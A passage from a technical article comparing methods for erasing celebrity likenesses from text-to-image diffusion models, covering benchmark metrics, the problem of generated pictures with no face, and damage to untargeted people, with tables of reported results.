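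Shivam and colleagues also use an SAE, but they adjust how much they remove. They calculate a direction from the average features of other prompts to the average features of prompts that name the target. They then measure how far each vector in a new prompt lies along this direction and subtract at most that amount. A vector that does not point towards the target stays the same.

The text encoder's direction for Elon Musk seems to represent more than his name. The phrase "CEO of Tesla" produced 63 percent as much signal along that direction as his name did, while Bill Gates's name produced little. The encoder therefore represents different descriptions of Musk similarly, as some language models do with different spellings of a name.

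Farashah and colleagues retrain the text encoder. For each celebrity, they use a language model to write ten prompts with the name and, for each, five similar prompts without it. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the vectors of the two kinds of prompt apart, while the encoder learns to produce vectors that the discriminator cannot tell apart. An extra term in the loss keeps the vectors for prompts without the name close to their original values. The U-Net receives only these vectors from the prompt, so if no classifier could tell the two kinds apart, the U-Net could not either, and naming the celebrity would no longer make the face more likely to appear.

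### Two accuracies and a missing face

A common benchmark for erasing celebrities relies on a classifier that names the face in each generated picture. One accuracy, Acc(erased), is the share of pictures of erased people that the classifier names correctly, and should be low. The other, Acc(kept), is the same share for people the generator should still be able to draw, and should be high. The overall score is a harmonic mean:

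H = 2 × (1 − Acc(erased)) × Acc(kept) / (1 − Acc(erased) + Acc(kept))

An unedited generator with both accuracies at 90 percent would score only 0.18, because it has erased almost nothing. A generator that produced only noise would score 0.

Farashah and colleagues tested their method by erasing one, five or ten celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and checking the effect on 100 others. Acc(erased) stayed below 1 percent in every case. Acc(kept) was 89.8 percent for the original generator, 89.7 percent after they erased one person and 82.6 percent after they erased ten. The number of people erased may not explain all of this decline, because the ten did not include Melania Trump, the person they erased alone.

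A picture with no face counts as unrecognised, so a method can lower Acc(erased) by making the generator leave out the face, for example by drawing an empty podium when the prompt names a politician. If only 70 percent of a method's pictures contain a face and Acc(erased) is 7 percent, the classifier still recognises the target in one in ten of the pictures that do contain a face.

How often the classifier can detect a face in pictures of erased celebrities affects comparisons between erasure methods. After erasure with ESD, only 66.0 to 73.6 percent of these pictures contained a detectable face, compared with above 98 percent for UCE and GLoCE and at least 96.8 percent for Farashah and colleagues' method. GLoCE adds a module for each erased person that switches on only when the picture's features match. It had slightly better overall scores than Farashah and colleagues' method after erasing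 five or ten people, because it did less damage to pictures of other people, but 5.2 percent of its pictures of erased people were still recognisable.

Even low accuracy on clear faces doesn't prove that the likeness is gone. The benchmark counts only the classifier's first choice, so it treats a face as erased if the right name is a close second.

### Cut off from the name or gone from the generator

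A generator may stop drawing a celebrity because it no longer connects the name to the likeness or because it has lost the likeness itself. Which of these a removal method can achieve depends on what it changes.

| Method | What it changes | What it leaves alone |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | Weights of the U-Net | Text encoder |
| UCE | Cross-attention matrices that read the text | Text encoder and the rest of the U-Net |
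| Tian and colleagues; Shivam and colleagues | Activations in the text encoder | All the generator's original weights |
| Farashah and colleagues | Weights of the text encoder | The whole U-Net |

A method that doesn't change any of the U-Net leaves in place whatever its weights held about someone's face. In an example involving sexual content, Farashah and colleagues took text encoders they had edited for one generator and put them into another, FLUX.1-dev, without changing the part that draws the image. On prompts designed to elicit such content, a detector flagged 25 percent of the pictures, down from 66 percent. Because the part that draws was unchanged, the edit must have worked by changing the input that part received.

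ESD changes the U-Net and could in principle remove a likeness, but its loss measures only how the U-Net responds to the name. Pham and colleagues suspect that many methods built around a name mostly steer the generator towards something else rather than making the target itself less likely. Researchers have recovered some likenesses that generators appeared to have lost.

Farashah and colleagues cite earlier work that found visual attributes concentrated in a few parts of the text encoder but spread widely across the U-Net. This helps explain why cutting the link is easier. It also makes the text encoder a practical place to edit for a company that runs the generator on its own servers, where users cannot undo the change.

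Removing a person's likeness can only mean making that person no easier to draw than a stranger, because a good generator can draw people who weren't in its training data. The ideal comparison would be a generator trained on the same data without that person's pictures. Researchers use similar comparison models when they test whether a language model has forgotten invented authors.

### Damage to people nobody targeted

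Erasing one person can change how a generator draws others. Pham and colleagues erased ten celebrities at once and tested 15 others. A vision-language model rated how closely each face resembled the person named in the prompt, and the table gives the ratings as percentages. "Varied" is the version that uses Pham and colleagues' method, and AP, AGE and ACE are other retraining methods.

| Method | Erased people, original | Erased people, varied | Other people, original | Other people, varied |
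|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 11.78 | 5.50 | 31.68 | 46.15 |
| UCE | 4.48 | 2.83 | 31.42 | 24.40 |
| AP | 13.55 | 6.10 | 14.97 | 51.15 |
| AGE | 18.84 | 12.59 | 6.98 | 12.59 |
| ACE | 29.45 | 13.53 | 76.72 | 75.05 |

Varied prompts made every method better at erasing the targets. By this measure, they also made the other people's likenesses worse with UCE and slightly worse with ACE, although Pham and colleagues describe a consistent improvement for those people. The original version of AGE damaged the likenesses of the other 15 people so badly that their images resembled them less than the erased celebrities' images resembled the celebrities. ACE kept the others' likenesses at 76.72 percent but also left more of the targets' likenesses than any other method.

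An image generator may still hold a bystander's likeness even when its pictures of that person have been damaged. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) compares several methods using FID, which measures how much two sets of pictures differ. A low FID here means that the generator draws the bystander much as it did before. The methods include AdaVD, an earlier method that edits cross-attention values, and CARE, the paper's own method.

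| Erased person | Bystander | MACE | AdaVD | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | Marilyn Monroe | 74.80 | 6.68 | 3.29 |
| Bruce Lee | Tom Cruise | 71.20 | 13.11 | 5.89 |
| Marilyn Monroe | Bruce Lee | 76.23 | 7.88 | 5.92 |
| Melania Trump | Anne Hathaway | 73.49 | 6.52 | 6.85 |

MACE changed the pictures of every bystander by about the same amount, with FIDs between 69 and 78 across all 12 pairs in the full comparison. If resemblance to the target had caused most of the change, some bystanders' pictures should have changed much more than others. The pictures also matched the bystanders' names about as well as before, as measured by CLIP. MACE therefore seems to have altered how the generator draws people in general without erasing these particular people.

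### What faces have in common

AdaVD and CARE differ in a way that bears directly on separability. Both leave the generator's weights alone and change the values in cross-attention while it draws. AdaVD removes whatever part of a value v lies along the target's own value, t. Upman and colleagues argue that t mixes what is distinctive about the target with what every face needs, so removing all of it damages other people. CARE first reduces the shared part:

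d = (BᵀB / M + γI)⁻¹ t

v′ = v − g × (d·v / d·d) × d

The M rows of B are the values for a few concepts the generator should keep. Multiplying t by the inverse matrix shrinks the parts of t that are also large in those rows. A smaller γ protects those concepts more strongly. The gate g is close to zero unless v resembles t.

In an invented example, the first number in each value stands for "human face" and the second for what distinguishes Bruce Lee. His value is (3, 1). The concepts to keep all have the value (3, 0), γ is 0.2, and g is 1.

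| Value | Before | After removing t | After removing d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruce Lee | (3, 1) | (0, 0) | (2.92, −0.19) |
| Another man | (3, 0) | (0.30, −0.90) | (2.99, −0.19) |

Removing t erases Lee's face and identity, and most of the other man's face. Removing d leaves both men with a face but makes their values nearly the same, so Lee's name produces something close to a generic man.

The experiments suggest that this separation works only within limits. In a smaller test with γ = 0.10, CARE protected shared structure so strongly that it barely erased Lee. The CLIP score for how well his images matched his name was 30.01, compared with 30.77 for the unedited generator in the main test. At γ = 0.20, the score fell to 17.19. The choice of concepts to keep also mattered. When they were related to Lee, the score was 22.88, probably because protecting them also protected part of what makes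 him recognisable.

Upman and colleagues think Melania Trump is harder to separate from other people, citing the slightly greater change in Anne Hathaway's pictures when CARE erases Trump. This evidence is weak, because in the smaller test, where they ran AdaVD themselves instead of taking its results from an earlier paper, Hathaway's pictures changed less with CARE than with AdaVD (5.09 versus 6.93).

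Shivam and colleagues tested people they expected to be especially vulnerable to the edit. For each of eight targeted celebrities, they chose four related people, such as Joe Biden for Barack Obama and Natalie Portman for Scarlett Johansson. They compared each face generated after the edit with the face the unedited generator produced from the same prompt and starting noise. The average similarity was 0.160 for the targets and 0.760 for the related people.

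These averages cover only the pictures in which the software detected a face, 38 pictures of targets and 56 of related people. It detected no face in 20.8 percent of the target pictures, so some of the apparent erasure is again due to missing faces. The reference faces were also generated, so the comparison measures whether the generator's picture of Obama changed, not whether the original picture looked like him.

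A further test compared the same kind of edit with and without the SAE. Both versions erased the targets about equally well (0.387 with the SAE and 0.399 without), but related people's faces kept a similarity of 0.848 with the SAE and 0.722 without it. The SAE's features therefore seem to separate an individual from similar people better than the raw activations do, though still incompletely. Most people's directions overlapped little, but those for Cristiano Ronaldo and Lionel Messi overlapped more, so erasing one player could still affect the other.

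This can happen even if Ronaldo and Messi don't look alike. The edit acts on text vectors, and the vectors for two footballers may be close because captions describe them in similar ways. Editing the text encoder can therefore damage the likenesses of other people in the same profession, while removing a likeness from the U-Net would be more likely to affect people who look similar.

An engineer who wants to remove one person's likeness from an image generator can hope to isolate only what distinguishes that person's face from others, because the model uses the shared features to generate other people. The more alike two people look, the smaller that difference is. If a man has an identical twin, an engineer could stop his name from producing his face, but could not remove the face without also removing his brother's.
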